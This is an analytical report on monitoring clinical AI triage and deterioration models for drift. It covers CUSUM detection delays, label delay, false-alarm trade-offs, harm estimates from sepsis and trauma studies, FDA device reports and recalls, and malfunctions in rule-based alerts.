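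Clinicians' growing trust in a model can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of patients and clinicians notice 80% of the errors. They reject 8% of its outputs and miss errors in 2% of patients. Then the error rate doubles to 20%, but clinicians trust the model more and notice only 40% of the errors. They still reject 8% of outputs, so the acceptance rate doesn't change, but they miss errors in 12% of patients, six times the earlier share. The acceptance rate tracks the model's performance only if clinicians keep checking equally carefully.

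### Re-running fixed test cases

A hospital can also save a set of cases with agreed answers and run them through its system every week. The cases never change, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the software. For a conventional risk model, the check can be exact. If a saved record scored 31 last week and scores 34 today, something in the system has changed. The cases should enter at the start of the system, as dummy patients, so that the check can also reveal faults in the connections that supply the model's data.

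This check is especially useful for triage tools built on language models, because a hospital may access the model through a supplier that can change it without notice. Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that the name "GPT-4" had covered several versions that behaved differently. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Each check sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service. However,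 fewer than a quarter of the services on one large platform provide these probabilities, and a change in them does not show whether triage has become less safe.

Telling a harmful shift from a harmless one without outcomes requires clinical test cases. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran the same 45 cases ten times through each of 22 OpenAI models. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Newer models were not more accurate overall. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5 was the only model that sometimes failed to recognise an emergency. It did so in 2 of 20 attempts in one mode and 3 of 20 in the other, while its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, missed none.

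A hospital that had moved to GPT-5 could have discovered this only by repeating the test. If a model misses an emergency 15% of the time, running two emergency cases once each has a 72% chance of revealing no miss. Running each case ten times reduces that chance to about 4%. But repetition cannot make up for a lack of variety, and Kopka and colleagues had only two emergency cases.

Another widely relevant result is hard to interpret because it rests on few emergency cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases, each under 16 conditions, to test a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A follow-up, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), shows that this figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to only four cases. Those cases were all asthma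 attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The failures are serious, but they provide little evidence about other emergencies.

The wording of a case can also change a model's recommendation. In the ChatGPT Health test, borderline recommendations often became less urgent when the text mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their triage recommendations when patients' text differed in clinically irrelevant ways. A fixed set should therefore include several wordings of each case. Otherwise, an update could change how the model handles other wordings without affecting the test results.

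*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that someone also has to decide how much change is acceptable. The average score is not enough to judge this, because an update that corrects ten self-care cases but makes the model miss two heart attacks improves the average while making the tool more dangerous. A single headline figure can also hide large differences between models. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with physicians on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki. The best raw agreement was 61.7%, and GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure. A supplier that replaced one model with another could change the recommendations for many patients.

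A fixed set of test cases cannot reveal changes in incoming patients. A model would have given the same answers on a 2019 test set throughout the first wave of COVID-19, even though fever and low oxygen had come to mean something different. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) identifies the same limit for AI "judges", which check the output of clinical systems. It recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including outputs that the judge has accepted.

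### Two days that look identical to the monitor

Suppose a new infection reaches the hypothetical department. Its early symptoms look like those of influenza, but some patients become critically ill hours later. By coincidence, one day's patients have the same recorded details as the patients on a day before the infection arrived.

| | Before the infection | After it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded details of the 200 patients | Same | Same |
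| Alerts | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity estimated from the model's confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Critical patients with an alert | 9 | 9 |
| Critical patients without an alert | 1 | 4 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 69% |

The model now misses four critical patients instead of one, but its inputs and scores are unchanged. Its versions disagree with each other as much as before, any second model given the same inputs produces the same answers, and the fixed test cases produce the same results. Any monitor that uses only this information, including the tests on inputs and scores, is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm on either day.

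A better algorithm would not help, because the data don't contain the information that separates the two days. D3M's guarantee assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which rules out the second day. Clinicians might notice something that the record leaves out, such as an unusual cough, but not if these patients also look well to them.

Detecting such a shift therefore requires some information about what happens to patients, but not necessarily every outcome. Prediction-powered monitoring, for example, requires only a small random sample of true labels. If staff followed up 16 of the 160 patients who receive no alert each day, they would find about three critical patients per month before the infection arrived and about twelve per month afterward.

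## How long does detection take, and what does delay cost?

A model that has become worse keeps making extra errors until someone repairs it or switches it off. That delay has four parts. Label delay is the wait for each patient's true outcome. Statistical delay is the time it takes to collect enough outcomes to distinguish a worse model from bad luck. Together these make up the detection delay. After the alarm, staff need time to review it and find the cause, and then time to act. The cost is

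cost = extra errors per day × days of delay × harm per error.

A hospital can estimate the number of extra errors fairly well if it assumes a particular fault, but the harm per error is much less certain. The figures below for the hypothetical emergency department are illustrative.

### How many patients the chart needs

The department has ten critical patients a day, and its model normally misses one of them. The department's CUSUM chart adds 0.6931 for each critical patient the model misses, subtracts 0.1178 for each one it catches, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h.

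While the model works normally, the total tends to fall. D0 is the average fall per critical patient, or the average evidence per case that nothing has changed. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, the total tends to climb. D1 is the average climb per patient, or the average evidence per case that the model has become worse:

D0 = 0.90 × 0.1178 − 0.10 × 0.6931 = 0.0367

D1 = 0.20 × 0.6931 − 0.80 × 0.1178 = 0.0444

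Two standard approximations then give the average number of critical patients between false alarms, and the average number before a true alarm:

false-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1) ÷ D0

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) ÷ D1

Suppose staff will accept one false alarm per 10,000 critical patients, or about one every 2.7 years. Then e^h − h − 1 must equal 367, which gives h = 5.92. The delay is (5.92 − 1 + 0.003) ÷ 0.0444, or about 111 critical patients, who arrive over 11 days. In that time, the model misses 11 more patients than it normally would.

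A smaller fault is much harder to detect. If the miss rate rises only to 13%, each case provides about a tenth as much evidence, even on a chart designed for that rate. D0 is then 0.0043 and D1 is 0.0046. With the same false-alarm interval, h is 3.86 and the delay is about 625 cases, or just over 62 days. The model misses only 0.3 extra patients a day, but that adds up to 19 extra missed patients before the alarm, more than with the larger fault.

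This assumes that the department runs a separate chart for the smaller fault. If it relied on the chart designed for 20%, the average delay would be about 910 cases, or 91 days and 27 extra missed patients, according to a more general version of the same approximation. Running both charts would avoid some of that delay but produce more false alarms.

Most existing charts that track patient survival continuously require staff to specify the expected rise in the failure rate in advance. The chart proposed in *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) estimates the rise from the data instead, although a chart designed for the exact rise that occurs would usually detect it faster.

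The approximations also slightly underestimate the delay, because they assume that the total stops exactly at the limit, whereas a missed patient usually pushes it over. Hospitals can use simulation instead. For their chest X-ray charts, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of a stable product for each finding, then chose the limit that about 5% of the runs crossed.

### Waiting for outcomes, then waiting for people

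If every outcome takes 14 days to reach the record, both faults go undetected for 14 more days. The table compares this with a quarterly audit, in which staff count the misses among the quarter's about 910 critical patients. They normally expect 91 misses and investigate if they count more than 103, which gives roughly the same rate of false alarms as the chart.

| Miss rate after the fault | CUSUM chart, outcomes known at once | CUSUM chart, 14-day label delay | Quarterly audit, 14-day label delay |
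|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 days, 11 extra missed patients | 25 days, 25 patients | 72 days, 72 patients |
| 13% | 62 days, 19 extra missed patients | 76 days, 23 patients | 105 days, 32 patients |

The second row assumes a chart designed for 13%. The audit figures are averages for a fault that begins at a random point in the quarter. By the end of the quarter, the larger fault has typically added about 45 misses, and the audit would almost certainly detect it. The smaller fault has added only about 14, so the audit fails to detect it nearly half the time, in which case it continues for another three months.

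When label delay is included, the larger fault becomes slightly worse than the smaller one, because the delay adds 14 missed patients to the larger fault's total and only about four to the smaller fault's. Label delay also limits how much a better statistical test can help. In the 20% example, a test that needed half as many cases would prevent between five and six missed patients, while halving the label delay would prevent seven.

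The time after the alarm can matter just as much. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that finding the cause requires the model's developer, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians to work together closely. If that took five days and a repair another seven, the larger fault would last 37 days, and the statistical delay would account for less than a third of them.

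Real examples of the full delay are rare. In one, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

A slow alarm can also make the review harder. The platform in the chest X-ray study kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. If the department did the same, it would have deleted the data from the start of the smaller fault before its chart raised an alarm on day 76.

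Slower detection at a small hospital does not necessarily harm more patients. With one critical patient a day, the chart would take 111 days to detect the larger fault, but the model would still miss only 11 extra patients in that time. The 14-day label delay would add between one and two missed patients, compared with 14 in the larger department.

### Detection times in simulations

Most published detection times come from simulations or from replaying old data, and many are given in cases rather than days. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal images from Californian hospitals. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a diabetes complication that can cause blindness. They then simulated shifts by replacing the usual mix of images with images from a single group, and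 tested how many images they needed to detect the change.

A domain classifier worked best overall. The table converts the results into days for an invented clinic that takes 50 images a day. The grading model's sensitivity for patients who needed referral was 66% overall.

| New images come only from | New images used | Days at 50 a day | Share of tests that detected the shift | Model's sensitivity in this group |
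|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to interpret | 150 | 3 | 100% | Not measurable |
| White patients | 600 | 12 | 100% | 54% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 82% |
| The lowest usable image quality | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 66% |
| Women | 30,500 | 610 | 79% | 66% |

Detection time depended on how different the images looked, which does not measure how much harm the shift would do. The clinic would need 20 months to detect a shift to women only, but that shift did not affect sensitivity. The classifier detected the shift to patients with other conditions every time, although the model identified more of the patients who needed referral after it. The shift to White patients was quick to detect and harmful, at least for patients who needed referral.

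These shifts were also sudden and complete. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality images more common without removing the others, the tests detected weaker shifts less often. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a clinic testing monthly would get one about every 20 months.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested the effect of label delay in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They built a simulation from a survey of mental health among technology workers and gradually changed the links between its variables. When labels were available immediately, a monitor that tracked the classifier's errors raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. With a week's delay the alarm came later, and with a month's delay there was no alarm within the simulation's 20 steps. A longer run might have produced one, and survey answers are a poor substitute for emergency records. Still,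 the experiment shows that a monitor that works well with immediate labels can fail to raise an alarm in time when labels are delayed.

### What a missed patient costs

The harm from an extra missed patient depends on how much later treatment starts and how much that delay affects the outcome. A nurse may notice the danger anyway, or late treatment may still work, so an extra missed patient does not necessarily mean an extra death.

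The best-known evidence on delay comes from sepsis. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 New York State hospitals. Each additional hour before patients received antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for differences between patients. If 20% of patients normally died and a missed case delayed antibiotics by two hours, the risk of death would rise to about 21.3%, or about 1.3 extra deaths per 100 missed patients.

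Confounding could push that estimate in either direction. Doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, and many of those patients die despite fast treatment, which makes delay look safer than it is. But patients with vague symptoms wait longer for a diagnosis and may also be frailer, which would make delay look more dangerous than it is.

*Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam et al., 2018) avoids this problem by randomly assigning about 2,700 Dutch patients to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or usual care. The ambulance group got antibiotics about an hour and a half earlier, but 8% of patients in each group died within 28 days. This suggests that a missed alert may make little difference to many patients with less severe sepsis. Few patients in the trial were in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, so it does not show that delay is safe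 for the sickest patients.

For under-triage, some of the best evidence concerns injured patients whom ambulance crews take to a hospital without a trauma centre. *A National Evaluation of the Effect of Trauma-Center Care on Mortality* (MacKenzie, Rivara and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths at 18 US hospitals with a trauma centre and 51 without one. After adjustment for differences between the patients, 7.6% died in hospital at the trauma centres and 9.5% at the others. Crews usually take the worst injured to trauma centres, so the comparison relies heavily on that adjustment. Going to a less specialised hospital is also a different error from waiting too long in the right one.

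Studies of deterioration alerts come closer to measuring the effect of losing a working model. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic's records software. A score above a threshold triggered an alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. The alerts lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

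This design is much less vulnerable to confounding than an ordinary comparison, but the result applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the alert brings a doctor to the bedside early, staff may not need to call the rapid response team, so calls can fall even if patients do no better.

A randomised trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch tested a warning system that used nurses' records, with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer per 250 admissions. This is stronger evidence that warnings can save lives, although systems based on vital signs and other physiological measurements have had mixed results, according to the summary. The difference in mortality is an average over all admissions, most of which probably never involved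 a missed warning, so a hospital can't use it directly as the harm per missed patient.

Nahass and colleagues published a larger study of the Epic Deterioration Index in *NEJM AI*. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey's RWJBarnabas system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and automatically notified the rapid response team when a patient entered the highest-risk category. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) defines that category as a score above 60. The software did not notify the team if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

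After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The share of these patients' hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit, but *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes only an association, which is more accurate. The study compared outcomes before and after a change, so any other improvement in care over the same period would make the system look more effective. Measured differences between the two groups of patients explain about a quarter of the unadjusted 24% drop in the odds of death, and unmeasured differences could explain more.

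The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower a 23.1% death rate to about 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points, while rapid response calls rose by 12.2 points. If the extra calls had produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Other changes probably helped too, such as earlier visits to patients who would have had a call anyway. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers also credited staff education, greater clinical awareness and alerts in the records system.

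These estimates can be applied to the 25 patients missed because of the larger fault with a 14-day label delay.

| Assumed harm per missed patient | Extra deaths among 25 missed patients |
|---|---|
| No effect on deaths, as in the Dutch ambulance trial | 0 |
| Two hours' delay in sepsis treatment, New York | 0.3 |
| Care without a trauma centre | 0.5 |
| Loss of the whole RWJBarnabas benefit | 0.8 |

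None of these studies measured deaths caused by a drifting model, so the table shows only a plausible range. Even its highest figure would be too small to notice in the hospital's death rate. If 20% of critical patients normally die, the department expects 50 deaths in 25 days, and that number typically varies by about six in either direction by chance.

The total would be much larger if a faulty update reached 100 similar departments at once. At the highest assumed harm, the update would cause about 80 deaths in 25 days. If the departments pooled their outcomes, they would collect 111 cases in under three hours, and almost all the detection delay would be the 14-day wait for labels. Pooling speeds up detection only when the departments share the fault, and it could hide a problem at a single hospital.

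### The cost of false alarms

*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), an overview of the statistical theory, describes the aim as detecting a change with as few observations as possible while keeping the risk of a false detection tolerable. With a CUSUM chart, the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold h, but the delay grows only roughly in proportion to it. In the 20% example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five days. For the 13% fault, the same reduction, from one false alarm per 10,000 critical patients to one per 100,000, lengthens the delay from 62 to 110 days.

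False alarms can harm patients if staff respond by switching off a useful model. Suppose the department switches its model off for a week after each alarm, and nurses working without it miss 15% of critical patients. Each false alarm then causes 3.5 extra missed patients. Suppose also that a real fault raises the model's miss rate to 20% once every 1,000 days. The department can then compare different limits by the total number of extra missed patients. The table omits the label delay because it is the same in every row.

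| Average time between false alarms | Limit h | Patients missed because of statistical delay | Patients missed because of false alarms | Total per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3.72 | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| 1,000 days | 5.92 | 11 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 10,000 days | 8.21 | 16 | 0.4 | 17 |

The most sensitive chart is by far the worst, because its false alarms repeatedly deprive nurses of a working model. The other two are nearly equal, but the one with the lower limit would be better if real faults were more frequent.

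The result also depends on what staff use while the model is off. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three commercial AI warning scores with three simple points systems at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The National Early Warning Score, which staff can calculate from vital signs, performed better than the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the AI scores. A hospital that paused the Epic score and used the simpler one might therefore lose little or nothing. But eCART, another AI score, performed best of all six, so a hospital that paused it could lose more.

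A correct alarm may not justify pausing a model if the change it detects is clinically unimportant. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that users may question the value of pausing or updating a model in such cases.

Staff could instead keep the model running while they review the alarm. In the example, this prevents one missed patient every two days if the alarm is false, but adds one every two days if it is true, because the faulty model misses 20% and the nurses alone miss 15%. The better choice therefore depends on whether the alarm is more likely to be true or false. Staff should usually leave the model on after an alarm from the most sensitive chart, since about ten in eleven of those are false, and switch it off at once after an alarm from the least sensitive chart, since about ten in eleven of those are true.

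## What harm from undetected shift has been documented?

The death estimates for the hypothetical emergency department combined an invented fault with studies of delayed treatment. Direct evidence of harm would have to show that the data changed, that the change lowered the model's performance, that the lower performance altered staff decisions, and that patients did worse as a result. Each step may not lead to the next, since a change in the data may be harmless, a nurse may overrule a bad recommendation, and a patient who waits an hour too long may still recover.

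### How far the published cases reach

Very few of the hospital cases described so far get beyond the second link.

| Link | What a study has to show | Hospital cases described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data changed | Inputs, scores or outcomes differ from before | More than a dozen |
| Performance fell | Predictions became less accurate or less well calibrated | About ten, on stored records |
| Decisions changed | Staff treated or prioritised patients differently because of the fall | One, and only in part |
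| Patients harmed | Patients did worse than they would have with a working model | None |

The second row includes the admission models in Southampton and Perth and the sepsis models in Boston. Researchers ran these models on old records. Nobody had used the predictions to treat those patients, so the errors could not have affected their care.

The surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic comes closest to showing the third link, because the University of Michigan paused its alerts. But the pause was a decision about the model rather than about a patient, and the alerts may not have become less accurate.

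No published case appears to trace patient harm to drift in a learned triage or deterioration model. Outside hospitals, Google's earthquake alerts failed in Türkiye, but drift was not the cause, and it is unknown how many deaths better warnings would have prevented.

### A sepsis model that was weak from the start

Two studies of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model often come up as examples of drift, although neither measured any.

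The better known study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

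The two figures come from different hospitals and use different definitions of sepsis, so the gap between them does not by itself show a steep decline. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. The Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria, and one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that means little to patients or hospitals (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Wong and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap, that the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging cases that staff had already recognised. Epic also disputed the choice of threshold. A higher one would have missed more cases, but Epic said it would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer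 false alerts (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

To show drift, researchers need at least two measurements at the same place, with the same definition of the outcome. The Michigan study provides one, from a ten-month period that began in the year Epic released the model. A rough second one comes from Wong and colleagues, who ran version 1 silently in the background while testing version 2 at four health systems, including Michigan. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, so it was at least 0.65 at Michigan in the winter of 2024–25. This doesn't suggest that the model's performance declined, but it doesn't prove that performance held steady for six years, because the definition of sepsis had changed and the study left out some patients.

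The second study compared the model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). These differences are between hospitals rather than between years, although people have read them as drift, perhaps because the period includes the pandemic.

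These differences are large. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

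A gap between the developer's hospitals and a new one is still a distribution shift, but it exists from the first day. A hospital can find it by testing the model on its own patients before launch. Monitoring for change would not reveal it. If staff set up a CUSUM chart with a normal miss rate of 67%, and the model kept missing 67% of cases, there would be no change for the chart to detect.

Neither study shows that the model harmed patients. In Michigan, it flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and doctors gave 660 of them antibiotics in time. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or about one patient for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged. Because the model added so little, a decline in its performance could do little harm beyond wasting staff time.

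### Reports of harm from AI devices

Regulators keep databases of medical device problems, and one might expect any harm to patients from drift to appear there. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's adverse event database to a set of 823 devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most came from two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter. Neither is a triage model, and the number of reports does not show that either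 is unsafe, because the database does not record how often people use a device and their makers may report more diligently.

Only two of the 943 reports concerned deaths, both of people who had used the glucose meter. One death was later reported to be unrelated to the device. In the other case, a relative mentioned many health problems and gave no indication that the meter was involved. One injury report looks more relevant. After software that analyses blood flow in the heart gave a negative result, the patient developed severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The result was wrong, but the company's investigation blamed a human analyst rather than the software.

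The database holds almost nothing that resembles drift, largely because of the reporting rules. A malfunction is reportable if a recurrence could cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This rule works for a monitor that fails to send an alarm. Babic and colleagues found two reports of such failures, both about a remote monitoring platform, and neither involved a severe outcome.

Reviewing cases one at a time doesn't reveal that a model has become slightly less accurate. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but only a person looking at all 100 cases can see it.

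The same problem would arise in the hypothetical emergency department. If its model began missing two critical patients a day instead of one, nothing would identify which miss was the extra one. A nurse who reviewed either case would find the kind of mistake the model had always made, and would have no malfunction to report.

Staff may not report a useless product either. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, doctors ignore a triage tool because they find it doesn't help them. They have no reason to report this to the manufacturer, which has no reason to report it to the FDA. The database also has no way to record a change in the patients or in the link between their details and their outcomes.

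All of the reports omitted the location of the event and 32% omitted the date, so researchers could not have matched a cluster of errors to a software update or a new laboratory test at a particular hospital. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that MAUDE cannot be used to determine how common any kind of event is, because events may be under-reported. Babic and colleagues also analyzed only FDA-cleared products, so their analysis excludes models that hospitals build for themselves.

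### Recalls

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled, meaning the manufacturer had to correct or withdraw them. They combined MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems into standard categories. Among the recalled devices, the most common problems concerned how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10).

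A fall in accuracy would fit best under "output", which covers results that differ from what was expected, but that category would also include a device that had been wrong since launch. An earlier analysis, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used five groups of causes, including measurement errors and changes made after launch, but it had no group for drift either. These studies therefore don't show how many recalls were due to drift.

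Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, which weakly suggests defects present at launch rather than slow decay. However, a quarter took longer than three years, and many of the devices were too new to have had time for a late recall. Devices without a clinical performance study were recalled three times as often as those with one (7.8% against 2.6%), which also suggests defects at launch. But devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone, and the evidence that clinical studies matter became much weaker once Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences.

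The two safety databases contained no reported problem for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled, just over half of all the recalls. A device with no reported problems can still have a fault serious enough for its manufacturer to act on.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

The best-documented comparison comes from older software that follows rules written by people. A typical rule might be "if a patient has taken this drug for a year without a thyroid test, suggest one". Researchers know exactly what such a rule should do, so they can work out when it broke and how many alerts it failed to produce.

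*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers used each rule's record before and after the fault to estimate how many alerts the rule should have produced.

| Alert | Cause | How long it lasted | Alerts missing or extra | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
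| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers reviewed alert counts |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users complained at once |
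| Blood-thinning drugs for heart disease | An outside drug database failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users complained almost at once |

These are counts of alerts, not patients, and one patient could account for many.

The amiodarone case is the most instructive for drift because an abrupt change in the data caused a gradual loss of alerts. The hospital changed the drug's code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule would not have applied to new patients until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, alerts declined slowly as patients with the new code replaced those with the old one. Over the whole period, the rule produced about 20 alerts a day when it should have produced about 28. Staff discovered the fault by chance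 after more than three years and repaired the rule in one day.

Finding the cause was sometimes much harder. The lead-test rule had acquired two extra conditions, on sex and smoking, with no values filled in, and the software treated these as never true. The edit was missing from the manual change log, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team eventually had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like.

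Extra alerts were far easier to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for a mammogram, a cervical smear and several drugs. But even though users reported the blood-thinner alerts almost immediately, the teams involved needed weeks to find the cause.

In a survey by Wright and colleagues, which did not use a representative sample, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had experienced at least one malfunction in clinical decision support. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 cases from 14 US sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. In 37 of them, the rule had been faulty since launch, and in the other 31 it had worked at first and failed later. Users discovered 37 of the faults, and reviews of alert counts revealed 17. At one hospital,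 an outside service that checked imaging orders sent no results for four days. No alerts appeared and nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the fault because the count had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

The problem persists. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine further cases in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) still lists changes in clinical advice, workflow, software and hospital policy among the causes.

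A few rule-based cases reach the third link of the chain. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on investigations of late diagnoses in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In some, notifications were not triggered because staff had used radiology codes that were no longer active. In another, a laboratory test had no cutoff for abnormal results, so the software did not flag an abnormal one and the clinician missed it. The missing cutoff was a gap in the set-up rather than a change in the data, but the inactive codes closely resemble what could happen to a model's inputs. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, notes that some lapses attributed to decision support have harmed patients. These include lapses caused by confusing screens as well as faulty software, so they are not evidence about shift in particular.

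### What carries over to learned models

Learned models depend on the same codes, units and connections as rules. One of the 68 cases arose when a hospital's software began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds, which would cause errors in a risk model just as it did in the rules. The Boston sepsis model lost accuracy because it relied on discontinued diagnosis codes, and the amiodarone rule missed patients for much the same reason.

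Detection is probably harder with a learned model than with a rule. A broken rule often stops firing or fires for everyone, and a chart of daily alerts will show either. A model that loses one of its inputs still produces scores, some above the threshold, so the daily number of alerts may hardly change. Staff also cannot name a patient for whom the model should certainly raise an alert, as the Brigham researchers could when they tried the amiodarone rule on test patients.

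However, losing one input may do less damage to a model that has dozens. The rule for two-year-olds stopped working completely, whereas the Boston sepsis models without diagnosis codes performed about as well as those with them.

The record of rule malfunctions is good evidence of how long hospitals can overlook a technical fault, but it doesn't show how often covariate shift or concept drift harms anyone. If older patients start to arrive, a correct rule about thyroid tests is still correct for each of them, whereas a learned model may be unreliable.

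### Is the harm rare, or does nobody measure it?

One explanation for the missing cases is that clinicians make up for the model's errors, and some evidence supports this. In Michigan, most patients the sepsis model correctly flagged got antibiotics in time. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised almost as many cardiac arrests without the model's alert as with it. In the Dutch ambulance trial, earlier antibiotics did not reduce deaths. When sepsis alerts soared in 2020, nurses complained and the hospital acted within weeks.

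But most of this evidence concerns models that added little in the first place, or errors that staff could see. Nurses notice a flood of false alerts because each one interrupts them, but nothing draws their attention to a missing alert. The lack of complaints from doctors during the four days without imaging alerts is therefore hard to interpret. They may not have needed the alerts, or they may not have known that any were due.

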